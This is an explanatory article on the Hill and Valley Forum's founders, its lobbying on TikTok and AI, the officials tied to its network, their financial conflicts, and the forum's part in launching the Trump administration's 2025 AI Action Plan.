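# The Hill and Valley Forum's ties to the Trump administration's technology and AI policy

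## What the Hill and Valley Forum is and what its founders wanted

The Hill and Valley Forum is a Washington gathering of technology investors, company founders, lawmakers and federal officials. It is named after Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley. It holds an annual public conference, private dinners and occasional events with other hosts. Its three founders are Jacob Helberg, a former Google policy adviser who later advised the chief executive of the defense contractor Palantir; Christian Garrett, a partner at the venture-capital firm 137 Ventures; and Delian Asparouhov, a partner at Founders Fund, the billionaire Peter Thiel's venture firm. In a press release, The Hill & Valley Forum (2026) called itself a "bipartisan, bicoastal alliance of technology accelerationists", meaning people who want technology to develop faster.

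Helberg became an under secretary of state in Donald Trump's second term, and the forum co-hosted the July 2025 event at which the administration presented its AI Action Plan, as Fortune (2025) reported. How far such ties shaped policy is disputed, and the answer depends largely on what the founders and their circle were asking for before any of them held office.

### From private dinners to a conference

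Helberg worked at Google from 2016 to 2020, mostly on election integrity and misinformation. In 2021 he published *The Wires of War*, a book about a technological conflict between Western democracies and authoritarian states such as China and Russia. Helberg said that Kevin McCarthy, the Republican congressman and later Speaker of the House, passed it around to colleagues. In 2022 Helberg invited about 100 venture capitalists and lawmakers to a dinner on Washington's Embassy Row, according to the Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, a Washington Post report from May 2024. The dinner was meant to introduce legislators to the few Silicon Valley companies that then wanted to sell defense technology to the government. Founders Fund had financed many of them, including the weapons maker Anduril. Helberg's husband, Keith Rabois, a top partner at Founders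 Fund, attended the dinner.

Autumn 2022 is the better date for the forum's first gathering, though some accounts put it in 2023. On March 20, 2023, The Washington Times (2023) reported that Representative Mike Gallagher had been impressed by the forum's first event "last fall", and that Helberg had begun building the forum the summer before. A New York Times article in the Las Vegas Sun (2024) described the first gathering as a private dinner held in 2023 and devoted largely to TikTok. That dinner took place two days after the Washington Times report, so "last fall" can hardly refer to it. The March dinner was the one the national press covered, which may explain the confusion.

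About 200 people were expected at that second dinner, at the Library of Congress. The investment firms Founders Fund, 137 Ventures and Caffeine Capital paid for it, according to Bloomberg's *China Hawks Dine on Seared Branzino And Lament Threat to US* (2023). Helberg also paid, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley and Capitol Hill Build an Anti-China Alliance* (2023). Much of the money therefore came from the founders and their employers. Founders Fund also sponsored the 2024 dinner.

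The first public conference took place at the Capitol on May 1, 2024, with about four hours of talks and a closed dinner afterwards. The next, on April 30, 2025, filled most of a day in a 450-seat theater in the Capitol Visitor Center. More than 40 panelists spoke, ten of them members of Congress (Black, 2025, *Welcome to the China Hawk Industrial Complex*). By March 24, 2026, the forum had moved to the larger Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, with 1,500 people inside and hundreds more in line outside (Dwoskin, 2026, *Welcome to the war party*). It had also registered as a nonprofit and hired full-time staff, and Garrett and Asparouhov planned to publish policy papers, according to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with them (*Hill & Valley Forum preview*, 2026).

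### The campaign against TikTok

Helberg's first major cause in Washington was opposing TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. For more than a year he accepted every speaking engagement and television spot, invited lawmakers to his home in Miami and flew to the capital three times a week. He had a standing that ordinary lobbyists lack because McCarthy had appointed him to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on security threats from China. The March 2023 dinner took place the night before TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, testified to Congress. The organizers told Bloomberg that the timing was a coincidence, though Helberg had told The Washington Times that he planned to urge lawmakers to dismiss Chew's pleas. In April 2024 he and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and regular speaker at the forum, signed a full-page newspaper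 advertisement that called the app a Chinese "weapon of war".

Helberg argued in WNYC Studios' *How a Tech Executive Lobbied Lawmakers for the TikTok Ban* that ByteDance employees in China could hand over American data without telling TikTok's American offices, because a 2017 Chinese law obliges organizations and citizens to help state intelligence and keep that help secret. When the interviewer asked how he knew this was happening, Helberg replied that one could "easily imagine a scenario". He then cited a former employee, Evan Turner, who said that a manager in China had made him send spreadsheets of American users' data to Beijing. ByteDance denies doing the Chinese government's bidding. Helberg had a good argument that Beijing could compel access and some testimony that data had moved, but this falls well short of supporting his claim that TikTok was China's most potent espionage operation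 ever against the United States.

The risk was enough to persuade Congress. The House passed a bill by 352 votes to 65, the Senate passed a revised version by 79 to 18 as part of a foreign-aid package, and President Joe Biden signed it on April 24, 2024. The Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps* explains that the law generally bars American companies from distributing, maintaining or updating an app that a foreign adversary controls unless the owner sells it. ByteDance had 270 days to sell TikTok, and the president could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 123*. The sale took far longer, and Trump did not sign an order approving a joint venture with majority American ownership until September 2025, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*.

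The Washington Post credited Helberg's group with "helping draft and promote" the law, but only the promotion is well documented. A New York Times account, reproduced in full in the Office of Steve Scalise's *ICYMI* (2024), attributes the drafting to Scalise (the House majority leader), a handful of other lawmakers and their aides, and the House's select committee on China, with the Justice Department advising on how to survive a court challenge. It mentions Helberg and Khosla only as Silicon Valley figures who spoke in favor of the bill. Bijan Koohmaraie, a counsel to Scalise, said that no company had any influence or helped with the drafting from outside. He had an obvious interest in keeping the credit in the office, and a denial about companies does not quite cover a private individual like Helberg. Still, a separate Wall Street Journal reconstruction, republished by To Vima, gives much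 the same account and does not mention Helberg.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who studies AI policy, told the Post that the group had pushed to ban a whole platform "on the speculation of self-interested tech millionaires". He said the same people were now warning of AI's dangers when they really wanted the government to put money into their products and otherwise leave them alone. Helberg called such criticism "unhealthy" and argued that companies profited from making weapons for the government in the Second World War, but the whole country benefited even more.

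That reply amounts to conceding the private gain and calling it irrelevant. It works fairly well for defense contracts, where the public at least gets the weapons, but poorly for TikTok, because the gain there would go to the app's competitors. Bloomberg had reported that some in the group held financial interests in those competitors. Helberg argued differently about TikTok. He told WNYC Studios that Palantir, his employer, was not involved and would not benefit, and he and Khosla stated in their advertisement that neither of them stood to gain or lose. No one has produced evidence that Palantir gained from the law. Calo's charge is stronger against the wider circle of investors than against Palantir.

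### What the network asked for

By early 2024 the agenda had widened from TikTok to AI. Technology executives planned to use the May conference to lobby against AI rules they considered onerous and to seek more federal spending on AI and looser immigration rules for AI experts, according to a New York Times article carried by the Las Vegas Sun. Forum founders, funders and regular speakers repeated these requests through 2025, along with others about supply chains and China.

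Helberg was the most explicit about regulation. Forbes (2024) reported in July that he thought existing laws already governed AI appropriately and that "a morass of red tape" would hurt the United States in its competition with China. By then, according to the Post's unnamed sources, he and his associates were drafting an executive order for a second Trump presidency that would undo Biden's AI rules. On privacy, he complained to WNYC Studios about "a patchwork of 50 different laws" and suggested a single federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws. That argument is easy to extend to AI. Forbes found that his wish to scrap Biden's order had put him at odds with some prominent Silicon Valley leaders who had backed him on TikTok.

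Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, linked the talk of China to the dislike of regulation. She told the Times that if the aim is to slow China down, the counterpart is "minimal friction and regulation for U.S. companies".

Federal money had been at stake since the Embassy Row dinner, which was held to bring defense start-ups and legislators together. In May 2024, sources told the Post that Helberg's group would press for AI grants and contracts that could benefit many of its members. Responsible Statecraft reported that panelists at that month's conference called for less regulation of the weapons industry. In remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2024), Josh Wolfe of the venture firm Lux Capital said the United States did not need China's policy of forced cooperation between companies and the military, but did need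 motivated people. A year later, speakers wanted the Defense Department to overcome its aversion to new technology.

The Post also reported in May 2024 that the group was designing legislation to move the AI supply chain, including semiconductors, to domestic manufacturers. Minerals and energy were prominent by April 2025, when the forum's *Hill and Valley Forum 2025* listed a session on "Reclaiming America's Energy and Mineral Supply Chains". Responsible Statecraft's *Tech bros go to Washington* reported that Helberg opened the April conference by calling for a "reindustrialization revolution". At the same conference, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, praised the new administration for supporting "onshoring manufacturers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Comes to DC to Push for More AI, Less Government* (2025).

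The forum's founders and speakers also favored a harder line on China. At the March 2023 dinner, Thiel compared relations between the two countries to a codependent marriage, and Khosla warned that whoever dominated AI would have "huge economic power". A year later, Khosla told the Times that Americans must "treat China as an adversary". In May 2024, Helberg declared that Silicon Valley's era of neutrality was over. Joshua Kushner, founder of the venture firm Thrive Capital and an investor in OpenAI, told the 2025 conference to treat the moment as "an absolute crisis", a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled investors with a powerful model. By 2026, however, lawmakers and companies at the forum disagreed about selling advanced chips to China, as Munis (2026) observed in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*.

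The request for skilled immigration conflicted most with Trump's politics. At the April 2025 conference, Khosla said that if the country could do one thing, it should "proactively go woo" people with doctorates in mathematics, physics or AI. Kushner wanted the best people in the world building alongside American companies, and Wolfe hoped for a brain drain from China. Qasar Younis, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company Applied Intuition, wanted to attract doctoral students from China and Russia, but with safeguards against espionage. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, agreed that the country should keep "the brightest minds". Confino (2025), in *Inside Washington's tech summit, Silicon Valley's elite gently make the case*, noted that none of these speakers mentioned the Republicans' months-old quarrel over H-1B visas, which technology firms use to hire many skilled foreigners.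 It was a Democrat, Senator Jack Reed, who said that the administration's threats over immigration would make the country lose talent.

### The claim to be bipartisan

Reed's presence is evidence for the forum's description of itself. So is the presence of Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, who attended the closed dinner in 2024, and of Senator Cory Booker, who told the AI executives on a panel that day that they had left him "humbled and in awe". When Dwoskin questioned the claim in 2026, the forum's head of communications, Marcy Simon, pointed to two Democratic speakers at that year's event, Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative Josh Gottheimer. Simon said the forum would continue the same dialogue "whatever administration is in power". Not everyone in the network supported Trump, and Khosla was about to host a fundraiser for Biden when he spoke in May 2024.

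The three founders themselves support Trump, Dwoskin reported. Helberg gave $1.5 million to Democrats in the 2020 election, by Forbes's count, and had given more than $1 million to pro-Trump groups by July 2024. He said in Jewish Insider's *Top Silicon Valley donor cites anti-Israel left in his shift from Biden* (2024) that he shifted because the left had come to divide the world into oppressors and oppressed and antisemitism was growing. He also cited his dislike of Biden's tax proposals and said Republicans were closer to his views on China. An unnamed acquaintance told Forbes that Helberg had no view on AI until recently. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of opportunism, particularly since Helberg had published a book on the contest with China three years earlier.

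Newcomer and Renbarger (2024), in *Silicon Valley on the Hill*, counted twelve Republican and seven Democratic elected officials on stage at the 2024 conference. Politico called the event "MAGA-tinged"; Helberg retorted that the word was "BIPARTISAN". In a recorded message shown to the audience, Trump, then the presumptive Republican nominee, thanked Helberg for a "very productive" meeting on AI. Asparouhov celebrated afterwards that every major defense technology fund was now "sharing a stage with DJT" (Trump). Newcomer and Renbarger heard little on stage about Trump having come out against the TikTok bill that March, while Biden supported it (Fortune, 2024).

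Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, dismissed the forum in 2026 as "a right-wing knockoff" of the Aspen Security Forum, an older conference where officials meet academics and contractors. That description understates Democrats' involvement, since senior Democrats kept attending and at least one criticized the administration there. But having speakers from both parties does not make the forum's leadership neutral, and by 2024 its best-known founder was a major donor to one of the two presidential candidates.

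### What would count as influence

A later policy that resembles the network's requests proves little about the forum's influence, because so many others were making requests. More than 450 companies, nonprofits, universities and trade groups reported lobbying on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets published in the Las Vegas Sun. A policy is a sign of the forum's influence only if the network asked for it first, few others were asking for it, and a named person or document connects the request to the decision.

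Even the TikTok law does not meet this demanding standard. Trump had tried to force a sale in 2020, before the forum existed, and by March 2023, 18 senators were backing a bill that would have let Biden ban the app. Federal money for AI does not meet it either. Schumer's plan to spend at least $32 billion on AI research and development went back to 2021, The Washington Times reported, a year before the dinner on Embassy Row. The connection is easiest to establish where someone from the network took a government post and then acted on a request the network had already made.

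## Which officials came from the forum's network

In the spring of 2026 Dwoskin wrote in The Washington Post that the Hill and Valley set had seen "several of its own go into government". She named Helberg at the State Department, David Sacks at the White House and Emil Michael at the Pentagon. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also came to the administration from the technology industry. Of these four, only Helberg has a documented role in the forum from before he entered government. The others have a much looser connection to it through the investors they moved among, and two of them had worked with Peter Thiel.

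### Jacob Helberg

Co-founding the forum was one of several things that recommended Helberg for a job in the administration. He was senior adviser to Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, from 2023 to 2025, and sat on the congressional commission on China until 2024. He was also a large donor. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, lists contributions to pro-Trump committees in the 2024 election totaling about $1.97 million, including $100,000 from his consulting company. In February 2024 he paid $100,000 to attend a donor gathering at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. In April he met Trump alone in New York, and he and his husband, Keith Rabois, held a fundraiser in Miami for JD Vance, then a senator. The forum gave Helberg standing among lawmakers, but he might well have received a post without it, given his donations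 and his private meeting with Trump.

Trump announced on December 10, 2024, that Helberg would be under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, a post also known as under secretary for economic affairs. Helberg took office on October 16, 2025. He opened the forum's April 2025 conference as a nominee. The online description of *The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast* (2023), by Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett, which the hosts updated after that conference, identified him as both a co-host and under secretary designate. He was still waiting to take office when the forum co-hosted the launch of the AI Action Plan in July. By September 5 he was also advising the White House Council of Economic Advisers, according to a photo caption in Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg is betting AI will be a bridge* (2026).

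Jacob Helberg's portfolio covers technology, diplomacy and supply chains. He has used it mainly to bring other governments into Pax Silica, the State Department's coalition for securing AI supply chains, and to negotiate on trade. He still held the post in December 2026, when he arrived in New Delhi as the United States and India tried to finish a trade agreement (INDIA New England News, *Senior U.S. Economic Diplomat Jacob Helberg Visits India as Trade Negotiations Advance*, 2026). Helberg is the official with the firmest tie to the forum, but he does not control two of the decisions its network cared about most. His job gives him no authority over AI rules inside the United States, and the Commerce Department issues export licences for chips.

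### David Sacks

Sacks was an early executive at the payments company PayPal, co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*. He has long-standing personal ties to people in the forum's network. He and Thiel worked on the same conservative publication at Stanford and wrote a book together, and Thiel then brought him into PayPal, where Rabois also worked. George Packer, who profiled Sacks for The Atlantic, described this history in NPR's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026). Packer also described a dinner that Sacks gave for Trump at his San Francisco mansion on June 6, 2024, which raised about $12 million. A fundraiser that large explains much of why Sacks was appointed, and Packer does not mention the forum having any part in it.

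The one documented link between Sacks and the forum dates from after he took office. On July 23, 2025, *All-In* and the forum co-hosted the "Winning the AI Race" summit in Washington, where Trump gave his first major AI speech of the term, according to NYSE's *Winning the AI Race*. David Friedberg, another *All-In* host, had spoken at the forum's conference that April, and the forum announced him again for 2026.

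Dwoskin does not say what Sacks did at the forum before he joined the government. The Hill & Valley Forum's published list of past speakers and attendees does not include Sacks, Michael or Kratsios. The list also omits at least two senior officials who spoke in 2025, so any of the three may have attended, but these gaps are not evidence that they did. Sacks is better described as an ally whose podcast worked with the forum once he was in the White House than as someone the forum sent there.

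Trump named David Sacks to the new position of AI and crypto czar on December 5, 2024. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported that he would guide policy in both fields and act as a go-between for Trump, Congress and the federal agencies that deal with digital assets. The position came with no department to run, so his power depended on his access to the president and on how far agencies would follow him.

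Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep private work but may serve at most 130 days in a twelve-month period. Bose, reporting for Reuters, explained that the cap applies to days worked, not the length of the appointment. A part-time adviser could work two and a half days a week for years without exceeding it. On March 26, 2026, about fourteen months after the inauguration, Sacks announced that he had reached the limit. He told Bloomberg Television that he had "used up that time", according to a news report excerpted in Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). The same report said that his long stay had raised questions about how he was still in the job. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, added that he had not served his days consecutively. His fourteen months could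 therefore have complied with the rule, but none of these reports gives the tally of working days needed to confirm it.

Sacks went on to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) with Kratsios. The council can have up to 24 members, Fortune (2026) reported, and it advises the president and makes recommendations, according to The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The position was formally a step down, but Sacks pointed out that he could now make recommendations on technology beyond AI, and he promised to keep promoting the AI policy framework that the White House had released the week before. He seems to have kept much of his earlier role despite losing the title. In September, CBS News still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*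 (2026).

### Emil Michael and Michael Kratsios

Michael, a former Uber executive, is under secretary for research and engineering at the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Trump nominated him on Inauguration Day, and he took the oath on May 20, 2025, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025). He is the department's chief technology officer and directs its research, development and prototyping. He also oversees DARPA, the military's advanced research agency, and the Missile Defense Agency, and is acting head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the armed forces adopt commercial technology, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Emil Michael*. He was still in office on May 14, 2026, when he testified to a House subcommittee (*Statement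 by the Honorable Emil Michael*, Michael, 2026).

Michael has more say than any other official on Dwoskin's list over what defense start-ups want from Washington. The Pentagon spends roughly half a trillion dollars a year on contracts, and Dwoskin reported that a growing share of it was going to start-ups. Michael has celebrated how much private capital is now flowing into defense technology. If he had come out of the forum, that would be a significant link, but Dwoskin names him as one of the forum's own without describing anything he did there. Asparouhov has mentioned Michael and Vance as examples of officials who bring a technology background to government, without claiming that Michael belonged to the forum.

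The case for Kratsios is weaker still, and Dwoskin does not count him. He was a principal and chief of staff at Thiel Capital, one of Thiel's investment firms, before he joined the first Trump administration as chief technology officer of the United States and later served as an under secretary of defense. He then became a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, according to FAI's *Jennifer Pahlka & Michael Kratsios*, a podcast from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. He has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) since March 2025. He oversees how the government develops and carries out its science and technology policy, according to Milken Institute's *Michael Kratsios*. He was still director when he spoke at the institute's 2026 conference, according to Milken Institute's *A Conversation with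 White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026).

Kratsios had held two senior technology posts under Trump by January 2021, well before the forum's first dinner, and those posts are enough to explain his return to government. He is linked to the forum's network through Thiel, but that does not make him a member of the forum, and there is no documented instance of him speaking at its conferences.

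### Officials who only spoke there

Several other officials have spoken at the forum but have no known role in running or funding it. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum gave a keynote at the April 2025 conference, Fortune reported. He argued that the country needed far more electricity to beat China in AI, and he proposed federal investment in critical minerals and insurance for mining projects against sovereign risk, the danger that a government's actions will ruin an investment. Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, promised to cut regulation and overhaul Pentagon contracting so that start-ups could compete more easily, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers, tech execs gather to discuss national security priorities* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke at the dinner in Union Station that year, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

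Burgum and Waltz offered the audience much of what it had been asking for. Their speeches are poor evidence that the forum had changed anyone's mind, because officials choose friendly audiences and tend to tell them about policies they will like. The speeches do show that by the administration's fourth month, senior officials wanted to speak at the forum.

In January 2026 the organizers told Axios that administration officials were asking to speak at the next conference. The Hill & Valley Forum announced Jared Isaacman, the administrator of NASA, and Kelly Loeffler, who runs the Small Business Administration, as speakers. Isaacman talked about reaching Mars and building a permanent base on the moon. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisitions, discussed getting contracts to nimble companies faster and said that the "five walls of the Pentagon" were "no longer the source of innovation".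 He appeared alongside the chief executive of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, metals used in magnets and many weapons. The Pentagon had invested $400 million in the company eight months earlier, in July 2025, without a competitive process. The shared panel does not establish that the forum had anything to do with the deal.

Vice President Vance's connection to the forum is less clear. The forum lists him among its past speakers and attendees but gives no date, so he may have attended while he was a senator. He once worked for Thiel, and Helberg and Rabois raised money for him in 2024. These personal ties are closer than any known for Lutnick or Burgum, but they do not depend on the forum.

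### What Helberg and Sacks own

Revolving Door Project counted 1,614 entries, worth between $112 million and more than $426 million, under "other assets and income" in Helberg's 2025 financial disclosure report. The range is wide because officials report each asset's value as a range, not an exact figure. The reports also cover a spouse's holdings, so a good part of the total may belong to Rabois, a veteran venture capitalist. The entries include Nvidia, Intel, Microsoft and Oracle, the defense manufacturer Hadrian, and Garrett's firm, 137 Ventures.

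In his ethics agreement, Helberg promised to sell his Palantir stock within 90 days of Senate confirmation. The stock was his most visible conflict of interest because he had worked for Palantir's chief executive, but it was worth at most $250,000, less than a quarter of one percent of the lowest estimate of his total holdings. The agreement let him keep his interests in Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures, which have invested in a wide range of AI and technology companies, including OpenAI.

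Helberg gave up a small stake in his former employer but kept stakes in two firms close to the center of the forum's network: Asparouhov's and the one Khosla founded, where Rabois is now a managing director. He may have kept them because interests in venture funds are hard to sell. Conflict-of-interest law generally requires officials to stay out of particular matters that would directly affect what they own, but a policy covering entire supply chains can raise the value of hundreds of companies without being a particular matter about any of them. Despite its hostility, the Revolving Door Project does not identify a decision by Helberg that enriched him.

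Sacks faced looser rules than Helberg. Lai and Lowenkron reported that his appointment did not require him to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, though he had to recuse himself from matters that could affect his holdings. Outsiders therefore had less to check. In late 2025, five New York Times reporters examined hundreds of his investments, most made through Craft Ventures, and concluded that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role. Sacks denied it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Elon Musk defended him.

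Sacks answered that he had given up significant wealth by selling stakes in start-ups and funds, and that the Office of Government Ethics considered him free of conflicts, according to *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025), an essay by Fortune's editor-in-chief. When Shontell asked him by phone about a supporter's quip, "No conflict, no interest", he replied that Washington had too many think-tank intellectuals with "little real-world experience, especially with technology".

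If the sales covered everything his decisions could affect, they would be a good answer to the Times. The remark about think tanks is an argument for hiring people from industry, but it doesn't settle what they should own while they serve. Shontell is more candid about the trade-off. She thought it unlikely that Sacks, with an estimated $2 billion, had gone to Washington to enrich himself. But she accepted that he and his friends would "naturally benefit financially" from the administration's AI policy, and thought this was probably a small drawback compared with the benefit of having competent officials. Her alternative was someone like Orrin Hatch, the senator who at 84 had to ask Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. That comparison makes the choice look easier than it is, because a government can also hire engineers and executives who have already sold their AI investments, or require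 them to sell when they join.

Packer made a related criticism of PCAST. He told NPR that he believed only one of its 15 members at the time was an academic scientist, while the others included Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen. He called this "institutional corruption" because it turned a public trust toward private ends, though he said it might be entirely legal. The council can only advise, which limits the damage that a lopsided membership could do. But members who sell AI have an interest in the advice they give about it, and fewer scientists are there to counter that advice. Of the members Packer named, only Huang appears on the forum's list of past speakers, so the council overlaps with the forum but is not a product of it.

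### The dispute over the 2026 conference

At the March 2026 conference, Helberg announced an investment consortium that he had set up as under secretary with SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate, and sovereign wealth funds from the Middle East and Singapore. Dwoskin wrote that he had become, in some ways, "both the salesman making a pitch and the buyer who receives it". Helberg had helped build the forum as a place where investors could make their case to the government, and he was now speaking there as a government official.

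Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer, objected that too little separated the officials from the people who wanted contracts from them. He said the Aspen Security Forum had at least made "some attempt at window dressing" by including academics as a buffer, whereas the Hill and Valley event was "so transparent, so in your face". His complaint is odd in one respect, since the presence of academics would not stop anyone from lobbying an official over dinner. His point about access is stronger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had barred Pentagon officials from attending Aspen the year before, while the Pentagon's head of acquisitions was free to appear at Hill and Valley. Companies that wanted to meet such officials at a conference had good reason to choose the one run by Trump's supporters.

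After the article appeared, Simon, the forum's head of communications, responded that the event was bipartisan and was about "maintaining America's position as a superpower". That does not answer Painter's complaint about contractors and officials, which would apply equally if half the officials were Democrats.

Helberg also responded after publication, saying that he was not involved in organizing the conference. Nothing in the public record contradicts him. In January the organizers had told Axios only that he was likely to make an appearance, as they might describe a guest. But the forum listed him first among its founders in a press release that March, with his full government title, so it was still drawing on his office for prestige even if he had stopped running it. His statement also does not address Dwoskin's observation about the consortium, because he could have announced it elsewhere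 and chose the forum he had co-founded.

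## The AI Action Plan and the loosening of AI rules

### Revoking Biden's order

Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Biden used emergency powers to require safety testing for the next generation of AI models. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 agencies had also relied on the order to set safeguards for their own use of AI in areas such as government benefits, and to write a rule against discrimination in health programs.

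By May 2024, Helberg and his associates were drafting an order to undo these rules. Helberg declined to comment on the draft, according to the Post report carried by the Daily Herald. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Revolving Door Project concluded that Helberg "got exactly what he wanted."

Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order before anyone reported on Helberg's draft. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would cancel it on "Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party put the repeal in its platform the following July. That same month, a reporter saw another draft order that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank led by former Trump officials, had worked on. It proposed "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, an immediate review of burdensome regulations and "industry-led"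 agencies to evaluate AI models, according to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024). The institute said the document was not its official position. The article does not mention Helberg, though the two drafts may have shared contributors. The Heritage Foundation, a larger conservative think tank, was also drafting AI policies.

The revocation therefore does not meet the test of influence, because Trump had adopted the demand before Helberg's draft became public and many other people shared it. The revocation also changed less than the campaign language implied. The law firm Mintz (2025) called it "to some degree a symbolic first move", and a final agency rule does not automatically lapse when a president revokes the order behind it.

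The replacement for Biden's order mattered more. During the transition, Kratsios and his colleagues debated whether to write another AI strategy and decided they wanted a list of actions instead, he recalled in *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. On January 23 Trump told Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser to produce one.

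### The launch

Trump presented the AI Action Plan at the Mellon Auditorium in Washington on July 23, 2025. The forum and *All-In* organized the event in about ten days, after a slot opened in the president's schedule, according to TBPN Digest's *Zak Kukoff breaks down Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary of a talk-show interview. Axios (2025) named Sacks and Helberg as the co-hosts. Both worked for the administration and were using their private platforms to promote its policy. Helberg was by then advising the White House Council of Economic Advisers, according to the organizers' press release, reposted as Whom You Know's *President Donald J. Trump to Deliver Keynote Address* (2025).

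Helberg, Garrett and Asparouhov shared the stage with Sacks and the other *All-In* hosts. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) describes them interviewing Vance, Kratsios and Jensen Huang before an audience of several hundred. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, called the plan "an excellent blueprint".

Trump thanked Sacks for organizing the summit, then thanked the forum and asked Helberg to stand. He said he had met Helberg a year and a half earlier and decided, "Let's bring him in", according to Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*. If that rough date is right, they met after the rally in Iowa. Trump then signed three executive orders. One was meant to speed up permits for data centers and power plants, one promoted exports of American AI, and one barred agencies from buying AI with what he called partisan bias or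 ideological agendas.

Fortune (2025) traced the agenda to "the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires", a phrase that fits *All-In* better than it fits the forum. Among opponents, 95 groups called for a "People's AI Action Plan", but the main drafter of the administration's plan later said he had expected much harsher criticism.

### Who wrote the plan

That drafter was Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, the White House science office that Kratsios directs. Press accounts credited others. Goldman wrote that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former Andreessen Horowitz venture capitalist, produced the report. The organizers of the launch named only Sacks, their co-host, among its principal authors. On the day of release, Ball listed three authors in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*: Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting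 national security adviser.

After leaving government, Ball gave a fuller account in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He said that OSTP got the lead role in the administration's first days and "held the pen", and that he held it himself for most of the process. Whoever held the pen decided between the agencies' conflicting comments. Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks, and ran between 20 and 40 of these negotiations at once. The other White House offices saw the whole text about a month before publication.

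These accounts are consistent if Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio were the officials responsible and Ball did most of the writing. Ball has an obvious reason to overstate his role, but he described the process in detail and his version fits the assignment that Kratsios described. Krishnan may have worked on Sacks's share.

Neither Ball nor Kratsios mentioned the forum when describing how they made the plan. Ball said the text was about 75 percent similar to the final version by late April 2025, so the speeches at the forum's April 30 conference came too late to shape most of it, as did the July summit. He had done most of his research before he joined the White House. The forum's founders could have influenced him earlier or talked to Sacks in private, and such conversations might leave no record. They could also have answered OSTP's public request for comments, as about 10,000 people and organizations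 did.

The forum's documented contribution was a venue for announcing the plan, which had some value, although the administration could have held the event elsewhere. OSTP cannot order other agencies to act, and Ball thought it helped that the president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries announced the plan together. He also said that an event where the president will speak forces officials to finish their work.

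### What the plan recommended

The plan matched the forum's demands most closely on regulation. Under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", the administration told the White House budget office to work with agencies to repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). OSTP would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hindered them. The administration would also review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations to see whether they rested on theories of liability that burdened AI companies.

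Helberg had complained about red tape in 2024 and argued that existing laws already covered AI. Kratsios similarly told CSIS that the regulators who oversee medical devices should handle AI in those devices, and he contrasted this with Europe's single law for all AI. But the draft order that America First Policy Institute employees worked on also included a review of burdensome rules, and venture capitalists outside the forum had argued against Biden's approach. The White House followed up with the request for information, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*.

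Besides loosening rules, the plan included research on why AI models behave as they do, and it said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, would continue to help test them. Kratsios said that the government should evaluate the risk of AI helping someone make biological or nuclear weapons, but that such risks should not drive the whole strategy. The forum is not known to have asked for this kind of testing.

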